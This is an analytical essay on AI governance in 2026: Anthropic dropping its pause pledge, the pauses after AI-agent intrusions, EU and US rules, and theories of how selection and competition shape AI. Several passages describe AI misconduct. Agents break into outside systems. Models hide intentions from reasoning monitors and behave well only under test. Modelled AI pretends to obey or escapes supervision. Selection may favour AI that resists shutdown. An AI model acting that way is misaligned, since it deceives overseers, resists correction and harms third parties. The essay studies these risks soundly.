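In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

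Anthropic weakened a smaller commitment first. In 2023 it had also promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released such a model, Claude Opus 4, without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that it had changed its approach in 2024 and that its current policy specified which abilities would trigger the fourth level. It had not published the detailed tests for warning signs that it originally promised.

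On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version added a roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on risk and outside review. People outside the company can now learn more about the dangers, but the company has more freedom to go ahead despite them, so on balance protection fell.

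The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change, but thinks it broke promises that people had relied on and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, replies that the specific commitments were a mistake. If other developers continue, a company that stops may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer.

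The pressure in this case was that customers could leave for a rival that had not paused. But Anthropic acted on a forecast of such losses. It had never stopped training a model under the pledge, so nobody knows how many customers it would have lost by doing so.

Other parts of the policy had already spread by copying. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar frameworks, and GovAI notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The written safety plan spread most easily, and it is cheap to produce. Keeping the promise to stop could have been very expensive, and the company that made it dropped it after less than two and a half years.

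### Pauses after the 2026 incidents

During 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers broke into outside organisations' computer systems, mostly during security tests (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI and Anthropic then took some of the steps that Anthropic had just stopped promising to take.

OpenAI went first, disclosing in August a two-week pause in training and new security controls. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) lists the disclosure among the month's main developments. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models and halted the release of a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

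In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down because of the incidents and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He committed Anthropic to letting in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees, who check whether the company follows its own safety rules. The evaluators had started work by November.

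Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" involved.

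Protection rose, but it is hard to say by how much. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a one-time delay of six weeks stopped all progress while it lasted, the year's progress would still be about 1.8 times the previous year's.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced. This may fit Ralph Winter's expectation that investors would reward good corporate law, but one day's price is weak evidence, especially since the company had been on the stock market for only 11 days and its value had already swung by hundreds of billions of dollars.

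Amodei's own explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) relies on competition, a "Race to the Top" that he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This resembles the migration channel, with engineers as the migrants.

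The mechanism is plausible, because a few hundred researchers matter a great deal to these companies. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and job applicants have a reason to praise the values of the firm they want to join. thezvi raises that worry in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, along with a larger one, that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, which pushes its rivals to build more powerful systems as well as to copy its safeguards.

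Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer whose new model is much more capable, with an exception for safety work. In a social dilemma, one would expect a company to accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

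OpenAI has also asked for common standards, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under its proposal, developers would agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

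### Later duties and new bans in Europe

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, with duties that start on different dates. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the changes:

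| Rule | Original start | Start after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent | none | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material | none | December 2026 |

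The delay will affect some people for longer than 16 months. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new starting date is generally exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. If a firm starts selling a program for screening job applicants in November 2027, private employers could keep using it for years, and applicants would not get the protection they would have had if it had launched two months later.

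The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that some countries had not set up their enforcement bodies. These are sensible, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist yet. But the European Commission had proposed the delay as part of a package meant to reduce burdens on business and make Europe more competitive. Regulatory competition therefore probably contributed, even though no government had seen a mass departure of AI firms. The delay left job applicants, borrowers and others whom these AI systems assess with less protection.

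The new bans went the other way. They followed an outcry in early 2026 over sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The challenge came from below, from victims and others who could complain publicly. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company breaks the ban on intimate images if it intends its system to produce them, or if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result and its safeguards are inadequate. A system's ability to produce such images is not enough on its own to break the ban.

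The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, 3% is 600 million.

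It is unclear whether the EU can use these powers well. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff days before the powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the year's incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers who want the Commission to go further. They point out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

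### Have EU rules spread abroad?

EU rules could spread if companies follow them everywhere to avoid making separate products, as car makers did with California's exhaust limits, or if other governments copy them.

Several governments have adopted similar categories. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending. But its largest fines are about 30 million won (roughly 20,000 dollars), and the government said it would not impose any for at least a year. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk. Japan's law of May 2025 mainly promotes AI and has no penalties. These countries may have learned from Europe, but they may also have arrived at similar laws independently.

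In the United States, Colorado came closest to the European approach with a 2024 law that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to guard against discrimination. After Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued, the state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies on notices, and EPIC, a privacy group, says it lacks many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

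How far companies apply EU rules outside the EU probably depends on the rule. A developer usually trains one large model and sells it worldwide, so if the EU requires a test for dangerous abilities, people elsewhere benefit too. But if the EU requires labels on AI-generated pictures, the developer can switch them on only for European users. Companies can also withhold a product from the EU. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that handle images.

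Most leading developers signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, although Meta refused. Their signing is only weak evidence that the EU changed their conduct, since several already had the kind of safety framework the code requires.

According to Uuk, the EU is still asking other countries for a global agreement and had not persuaded President Trump by November 2026. It would have less need to ask if its rules were spreading strongly on their own. So far other countries seem to have adopted Europe's way of classifying risks more readily than its penalties, but there is too little evidence to quantify either.

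### State laws and the attempts to override them

American states have mostly increased protection. California's SB 53 of 2025 makes developers of the most powerful models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, take a similar approach. Amodei lists all three among the transparency laws Anthropic supported. Like the German car makers who wanted stricter exhaust limits, Anthropic had less to lose from such laws than some rivals, because it was already voluntarily doing much of what they require.

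Industry pressure affected how strict the AI rules were. New York's legislature first approved fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation, but after lobbying by technology companies, the governor agreed to a version that capped them at 1 million. The law still gave people more protection than having no law, but less than the legislators had voted for.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern who checks AI developers. SB 813 would originally have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405 proposed a register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. Independent checks would strengthen laws that otherwise depend on companies' own reports. But if developers can choose who checks them, auditors may compete by being lenient, as a private judge might favour whichever side brings him business.

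States have also had to defend their laws against the federal government:

| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | a ten-year ban on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | a presidential order to challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband money | Colorado rewrote its law before any ruling |
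| March 2026 | a White House request that Congress stop states from regulating AI development | Congress had not passed such a law |
| June 2026 | a draft bill to freeze state laws on how companies build AI for three years, in return for federal audits | its two sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | opponents denied that it had the authority |

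The White House argued that 50 different sets of rules would threaten innovation and America's lead in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). This argument appeals to both competition for firms and competition with China. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, makes the narrower argument that some services may leave states where the rules are too hard to follow (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Small firms could find the rules especially hard to follow, since they have fewer lawyers.

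A single national rule could be strict. The draft bill of June 2026 would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these duties would have expired after three years, along with the freeze on state laws. The bill offered more protection to people in states with no AI law, but it might have offered less to people in California.

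In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the July bill, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. If the new version becomes law, it would set a national minimum of protection that states could exceed.

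State legislatures also filter out most proposals themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count by Schruers's group, CCIA, of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law. These counts do not show whether the bills that failed would have protected people better than the ones that passed. Industry opposition doesn't always win, since Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill in 2026 that CCIA had asked him to veto.

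### Agreements without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord in which the companies agreed to keep internal controls and use outside auditors. It has no legal force. The accord may help careful companies by giving their rivals a reason to accept similar checks, but it could also make binding rules seem less urgent. Amodei welcomes the accord but has asked for compulsory testing and stronger risk assessments, which go well beyond it.

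The United States and China agreed the same month to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Each fears that the other will gain a military or economic advantage, so either may see caution as making it more likely to lose. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

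The channel could still be useful if an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, whose government then had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to be little more than a way of giving notice. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Sharing methods would not oblige anyone to delay a model that failed the tests.

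### Correction or erosion?

An optimist can see 2026 as a year of correction. AI agents broke into other people's systems, and within months their developers had paused, outside evaluators were involved and regulators were asking questions. Harmful images led to a ban, and voters elected a Congress more sympathetic to strict rules. Railton's theory of discontent would predict roughly this in a place where the people affected can vote, sue and complain.

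A pessimist can point out that Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise when rivals came close, and that Europe postponed its most demanding duties before they took effect. The pauses were temporary, and Amodei presents Anthropic's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Before the company dropped its pledge, he had written that commercial rivalry would make it harder to focus on the risks and that legislation was the only solution. Lockwood quotes the passage in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*.

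Both accounts can be true. Suppose a pause loses a company 30 million dollars of business if it pauses alone, but only 5 million if the law makes its rivals pause too. In an ordinary year, the company estimates that a pause would save it 20 million by making an accident less likely, so it would support such a law but will not pause alone. After a frightening incident, it raises its estimate to 40 million and pauses by itself. Once the fear fades and the estimate drops below 30 million, it ends its pause.

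In this example, harm prompts a correction, but competition then gradually undoes it unless someone makes it law first. The company's figures also leave out most of the damage an accident would do to other people. If that damage is large, pauses that the company rejects may still be well worth having.

The events of 2026 fit this pattern, but they don't prove it. Anthropic announced its longest delay months after the worst incidents, when one might have expected fear of another scandal to be fading. Amodei's beliefs about the danger may have mattered more than that fear, or he may have expected regulation and wanted to influence it.

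### What a few years can show

Most of these changes are poor examples of selection. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions published by July 2026, five of them that year. A company that revises a rule every few weeks is redesigning it, and any protection that results may come more from the people revising it than from competition. Legislators who add a ban after a scandal are also changing rules deliberately. Competition may determine which changes they can make, but Hayek gave it a larger role than that.

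Some rules also suffered setbacks before they had any effects. Legislators postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems before they were due to start, and Colorado's original law never took full effect. In both cases people reacted to predictions about what a rule would do, and many of those predictions came from companies that would have had to obey it.

There are also very few cases. If ten changes were each equally likely to increase or reduce protection, a split of seven to three or wider, in either direction, would happen about a third of the time. The actual changes are also not independent, because the same few companies, incidents and politicians contributed to most of them. Counting changes would also give a six-week delay the same weight as a law that may last for decades.

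The next few years should provide better tests. The new EU dates are fixed, so legislators would have to vote again to postpone the high-risk duties. If they do so after the standards are ready and the enforcement bodies are in place, the official reasons for the first delay will no longer apply, and competition for business will be a more likely explanation. Anthropic will face a test if it is still dissatisfied with its safeguards in January 2027 and a rival has just released a better model.

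## Whether selection would still protect people once AI does their work

The corrections of 2026 came about partly because AI companies and governments needed people. Anthropic needed engineers who could work elsewhere, politicians needed votes, and every company needed customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the pressure that has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests would weaken if AI did so much of the work that institutions no longer needed people. They argue that this would happen even if no AI system rebelled.

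### When institutions stop needing people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Problems in one system then spread to the others, until people can no longer influence what happens, or perhaps even get what they need to live.

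In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to paying workers. A café sells coffee to people because they have money, and most of them get that money by working. If AI does that work more cheaply, firms have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insist on human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. People also have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon take, which speeds up the change.

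Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. People might grow richer, for instance through welfare payments, while controlling an ever smaller share of the economy. Or AI firms might outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities. If a family's income grew by 2% a year and the price of land by 10%, after ten years the family would earn 22% more but could buy less than half as much land.

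The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that governments became more responsive because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to an oil-rich "rentier state", which can pay its supporters without relying much on taxpayers. But even an oil state needs people in its army, and they can refuse orders. Brazilian slavery collapsed soon after army officers asked not to be sent after runaway slaves. Automated forces might never refuse, and they could make it easier for a state to repress discontent than to make the concessions that discontent has sometimes won.

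Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on Boyd and Richerson's theory. Customs have needed people to practise them and pass them on, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. AI can write, spread and read cultural material itself, so a harmful ideology might outlast the people it harms. An early, mostly harmless example was "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

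The long survival of footbinding and the slow spread of customs in New Guinea suggest that cultural selection has only ever protected people weakly and slowly. Losing that protection would matter less than losing wages or the power to strike, unless harmful customs also started to appear much faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect this, because AI could try out far more variations than people can.

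One system also cannot easily make up for the failure of another. If wages disappear, a government can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

All four selection channels would change. A country with an army of machines could win wars even if its people were poor and unwilling to fight. A government would lose little when residents emigrated, and a strike would not stop production. Firms would choose a country more for its electricity and computer chips than for its workers. Rules would still compete, but how they treat people would have less effect on which ones won.

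### Owners, voters and oil states

Soon after the paper appeared, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people could stay in control if each AI system reliably did what its owner wanted. Owners could ask their AI advisers whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power from everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues deny that obedient AI is enough to protect people, because owners who want to keep up with their rivals may still hand it one decision after another. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting out far richer. That decline was relative, though, and few landowners starved. Greenblatt's objection is strong for people who own much of the AI economy, but weak for workers with no savings, who have no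 share in an AI firm and no wage to buy one with.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and many people to move into jobs supervising it. They think firms will keep control of their AI because a system that misbehaves is bad for business. If they are right, people would have time, while institutions still need them, to write protective rules. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require sudden change, and a slow loss of bargaining power may be harder to notice.

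The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But oil replaces only a government's need for taxes, whereas AI might also replace its need for soldiers, officials and workers, so oil states test the danger only in a milder form.

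Many governments spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because pensioners vote and because younger people love them or expect to grow old themselves. This is some reassurance, since it shows that people can keep legal rights after they stop being useful. But pensioners live in societies that still need most adults. The main disagreement is whether voting would still protect people if governments needed nothing else from them, and no country has been in that position.

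### Futures that nobody chose

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that evolution's success so far in producing minds, knowledge and prosperity is weak evidence that it will keep leading somewhere good. He calls the belief that it will the Panglossian view. The evidence is weak because nobody would be around to think about evolution on a planet where it had failed. Anthropologists who can visit only surviving groups have the same problem. Bostrom adds that even if past progress was inevitable, it might not continue.

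Bostrom imagines two scenarios in which people copy their minds into computers. In the first, these minds hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally their decisions. Minds that still do everything themselves can't compete, and eventually there may be a rich and complicated economy in which nobody is conscious. In the second, the minds stay conscious, but those that only work crowd out those that spend time on friendship, music and games.

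People could lose such a contest without becoming any poorer. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One spends all its returns on living well, and the other reinvests everything, so its wealth grows by 20% a year. After ten years the first group has as much wealth as it started with but owns only 14% of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster if it continued, because the other group would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about how well existing people live might be less troubled.

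In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. But farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers could raise more people and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

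This resembles the imaginary war between rules A and B, in which the rule that was worse for consumption won because it produced more arms. Agriculture also made later cities, science and medicine possible, but these did not help the people who lived during its first few thousand years, so whether it was bad for people depends on how many generations one counts.

Assadi describes three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the outcome:

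- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants.
- Countries or other powers could coordinate without a common government. The fishermen of Alanya managed this on a small scale, and governments did it worldwide when they restricted the ozone-damaging chemicals once used in hairspray.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. Some Andaman Islanders kept their old way of life partly because farmers could not reach them by sea until recent centuries.

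If none of these conditions holds, Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future. The chance of one is therefore at least the chance that all three fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

If someone puts these at 80%, 70% and 75%, the result is 42%, assuming that humanity survives and keeps control of AI in the meantime. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures. He argues that a person has to be very confident that at least one condition won't hold to dismiss the possibility. The result is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

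AI might make these conditions easier to meet. Assadi suggests that AI systems could preserve the goals people chose for them, since they need not age or die, and could help enemies verify treaties. But technology can also help people cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking inspection software that would let a country get credit for dismantling fake nuclear warheads while keeping its real ones.

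Bostrom thinks only a "singleton", a world with a single highest decision-making power, could reliably steer evolution. This power could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance. It could tax the most ruthlessly efficient ways of living and subsidise the worthwhile ones. If one country did this alone, it would fall behind countries that cared only about output. A singleton would have no rivals to fall behind, but its subjects couldn't flee to another country, copy a better-run neighbour or hope for rescue by a foreign army. Bostrom acknowledges the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression.

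### Natural selection or breeding?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because they differ from one another, some spread more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones. Selection usually favours organisms that look after themselves, and animals mostly help relatives or those that can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that advanced AI would have either reason to help people, so he expects selection to favour selfish AI that seeks power. AI could also evolve much faster than any animal.

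Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, which a process can meet without much resembling evolution in nature. Natural variation consists mostly of small, unplanned changes, whereas AI engineers deliberately make large changes with some idea of their effects and copy useful features from unrelated systems.

Boudry and Friederich therefore compare developers to animal breeders. Sheepdogs are also a product of selection, but farmers did the selecting and kept the dogs that obeyed and didn't bite. Developers could likewise keep the AI systems that are docile and obedient. Boudry and Friederich add that ruthless competition between companies isn't the same as blind natural selection, and draw comparisons with aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete fiercely, for example, but passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash.

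They agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which advanced AI could reproduce without human supervision, as feral animals do. Selection could then favour systems that resist being switched off, which could be very dangerous.

The comparison with breeding is a good answer to the claim that selection must make AI selfish, but it doesn't settle what the breeders want. People have also bred dogs to fight, and they have bred dogs with flat faces that owners like but that make it hard for the dogs to breathe. A developer selects for what its customers pay for, and customers may want an AI that obeys them even when that harms others. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only this kind of AI, because it is about obedient systems that make other people unnecessary.

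Breeders must also be able to see the trait they select for. When researchers penalised AI models for bad intentions visible in their written reasoning, models under strong training pressure learned to hide the intentions and still misbehaved. A dog can hardly fake a gentle temper for its whole life, but an AI system may behave well only when someone is testing it.

### When helping people pays

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests this idea with a mathematical model. The individuals in the model are copies of AI systems, each using a fixed amount of computing power. Copies that share a policy, such as those in one company's family of models, form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either uses part of its resources to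 provide a service to people, which makes it "aligned", or uses all of them to replicate itself.

If aligned AI only makes people richer and more numerous, selection does not favour it, because people can then support more AI of every kind. AI lineages that gave people nothing benefit as much as those that helped. The cooperative villagers in the canal example were at the same disadvantage against neighbours who did no digging.

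Helping can pay if people return the favour selectively. The copies in a lineage share software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable all of them at once, and people may choose to restore the copies that have served them. The outcome depends on these variables:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *f* | share of a lineage's copies that help people |
| *c* | share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping |
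| *p* | chance of a failure that hits the whole lineage in a given cycle |
| *s* | chance that people restore a copy that helped (for one that didn't, the chance is 1 − *s*) |
| *h* | a lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it |

If people offer only restoration, and choose better than at random, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *h*) / (2*s* − 1)

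The first term is the value of helping as insurance against failures. The second is the protection a lineage can get without helping, either because people restore the wrong copies or because it can restore itself. Alignment survives only if the first term is larger. A negative result means no copies help, and a result above 1 means all of them do.

Suppose a failure strikes in 2% of cycles and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources:

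| How accurately people choose | Self-restoration relative to human restoration | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

In the first row, a lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure. A lineage that always helps survives but grows 10% less in every ordinary cycle. A lineage in which 20% of copies help grows only 2% less in an ordinary cycle, and people restore a fifth of it after a failure. After 49 ordinary cycles and one failure, it is about 13 times as large as the lineage that always helps.

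People can do better by also rewarding helpful AI in ordinary times, for example with money or computing power. Selection favours lineages in which every copy helps if the extra reward that helpful copies can expect is at least as large as what they give up by helping. With 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of a copy's normal resources would be enough in this example.

Selection can also destroy the conditions that favour helping people. A lineage can invest in technology to restore itself. If people can fully replace a copy, then with 95% accuracy, each unit of resources spent on helping them brings nine units of restoration. Once the lineage's own technology does better than that, selection eliminates helping. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy gets less restoration as the AI population grows. This can end alignment without any new technology, provided AI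 can keep growing without human help.

People also have to keep checking which AI deserves restoration. This is a social dilemma because everyone benefits from helpful AI, but only the checkers bear the burden. In the model, if the benefits are shared equally, people who check leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If checkers keep some of the benefits, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it at the start.

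### Why some help may not be enough

Even if some AI keeps helping people, the rest may do more harm than the helpers do good. Suppose each aligned copy does people 4 units of good, each self-directed copy does 2 units of harm, and AI's influence grows without limit as it becomes more abundant. At least a third of copies must help for AI to do no net harm. If only 20% help, 100 copies do 80 units of good and 160 of harm. The human population can still grow despite this net harm while AI is rare, but it shrinks once AI is abundant enough. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, Lo and Zhao find that the human population eventually falls towards zero.

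If AI cannot restore itself at all, Butler is partly right. A shrinking human population can restore less AI, so failures reduce the AI population too, and AI does less harm. People may still suffer badly, but in the model AI can't drive their numbers to zero.

In intermediate cases, the outcome depends partly on luck. In some simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI, which increased the benefit of helping, but the AI population was also growing. In 52% of 1,000 runs with identical starting conditions, the share of helpful AI reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one successful run, the AI population suffered five failures in the first generation. In an unsuccessful run, there was only one failure, and AI became abundant before enough of it was helpful.

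Stricter control isn't always better either. Lo and Zhao consider AI that can obey, ignore the rules, pretend to obey, or escape supervision. Suppose inspectors make mistakes 10% of the time and penalise any AI they judge to be self-directed by reducing its replication. Obeying takes 10% of an AI's resources, pretending 15% and escaping 20%. With a 10% penalty, AI that ignores the rules grows fastest. With a 30% penalty, obedient AI does. With a 90% penalty, AI that pretends to obey grows fastest, because it avoids obedient AI's risk of being punished by mistake.

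If control ends, the alignment it produced can fade quickly. Suppose people then help all AI equally, serious failures are rare, helping takes 5% of a copy's resources, and AI goes through 50 cycles per human generation. Within one human generation, the ratio of copies that always help to copies that never help falls to about 8% of its starting value.

These results describe what would happen under certain conditions and don't predict whether those conditions will hold. Lo and Zhao say that the quantities in the model are hard to estimate. The model measures the number of people, not their welfare, so a crowded, miserable world could count as a success. It also assumes that each copy in a lineage chooses independently whether to help. If the copies all made the same choice, a mixture of helping and not helping would no longer protect the lineage, and selection would normally favour either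 always helping or never helping.

The least convincing part of the model is that the people who check AI disappear. This happens through inheritance over human generations, but real governments can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, and can start within a year. That solves the social dilemma for as long as the government wants good inspections. The argument then depends on whether governments would still serve people they no longer needed.

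### Changing what is selected

Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI may decide or own, taxes on AI revenue, and better ways for people to influence institutions. They expect limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit prevents, the more reason firms have to evade it. A country that limits AI when others don't may also fall behind, and the most powerful economies could eventually be those where people have the least influence. Other proposals try to change which kinds of AI and which institutions succeed.

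In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. This would replace part of the protection people get from soldiers and officials who are reluctant to carry out such orders. For example, an AI-run police force would refuse a president's unlawful order to arrest judges. This design would also affect selection if only law-following agents could get government work or insurance, because developers would then lose money by selling agents that obey illegal orders.

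Law-following AI agents protect people well against rulers who break the law, but poorly when the law itself is bad or rulers can change it. Slavery was legal in Brazil in 1887, and law-following machines might have caught the runaways whom the army didn't want to hunt. If companies with AI lobbyists gradually rewrote the law in their own favour, these agents would enforce it more thoroughly than people, who sometimes show mercy. Tying the agents to a constitution that is hard to amend would slow this down but not prevent it, since judges or their AI assistants could reinterpret the constitution.

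Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. The paper is about AI whose goals conflict with ours. If people can switch off such an AI or take whatever it earns, it has little to lose by attacking first, and people who expect this have reason to attack it. These rights would give both sides something to gain from peace.

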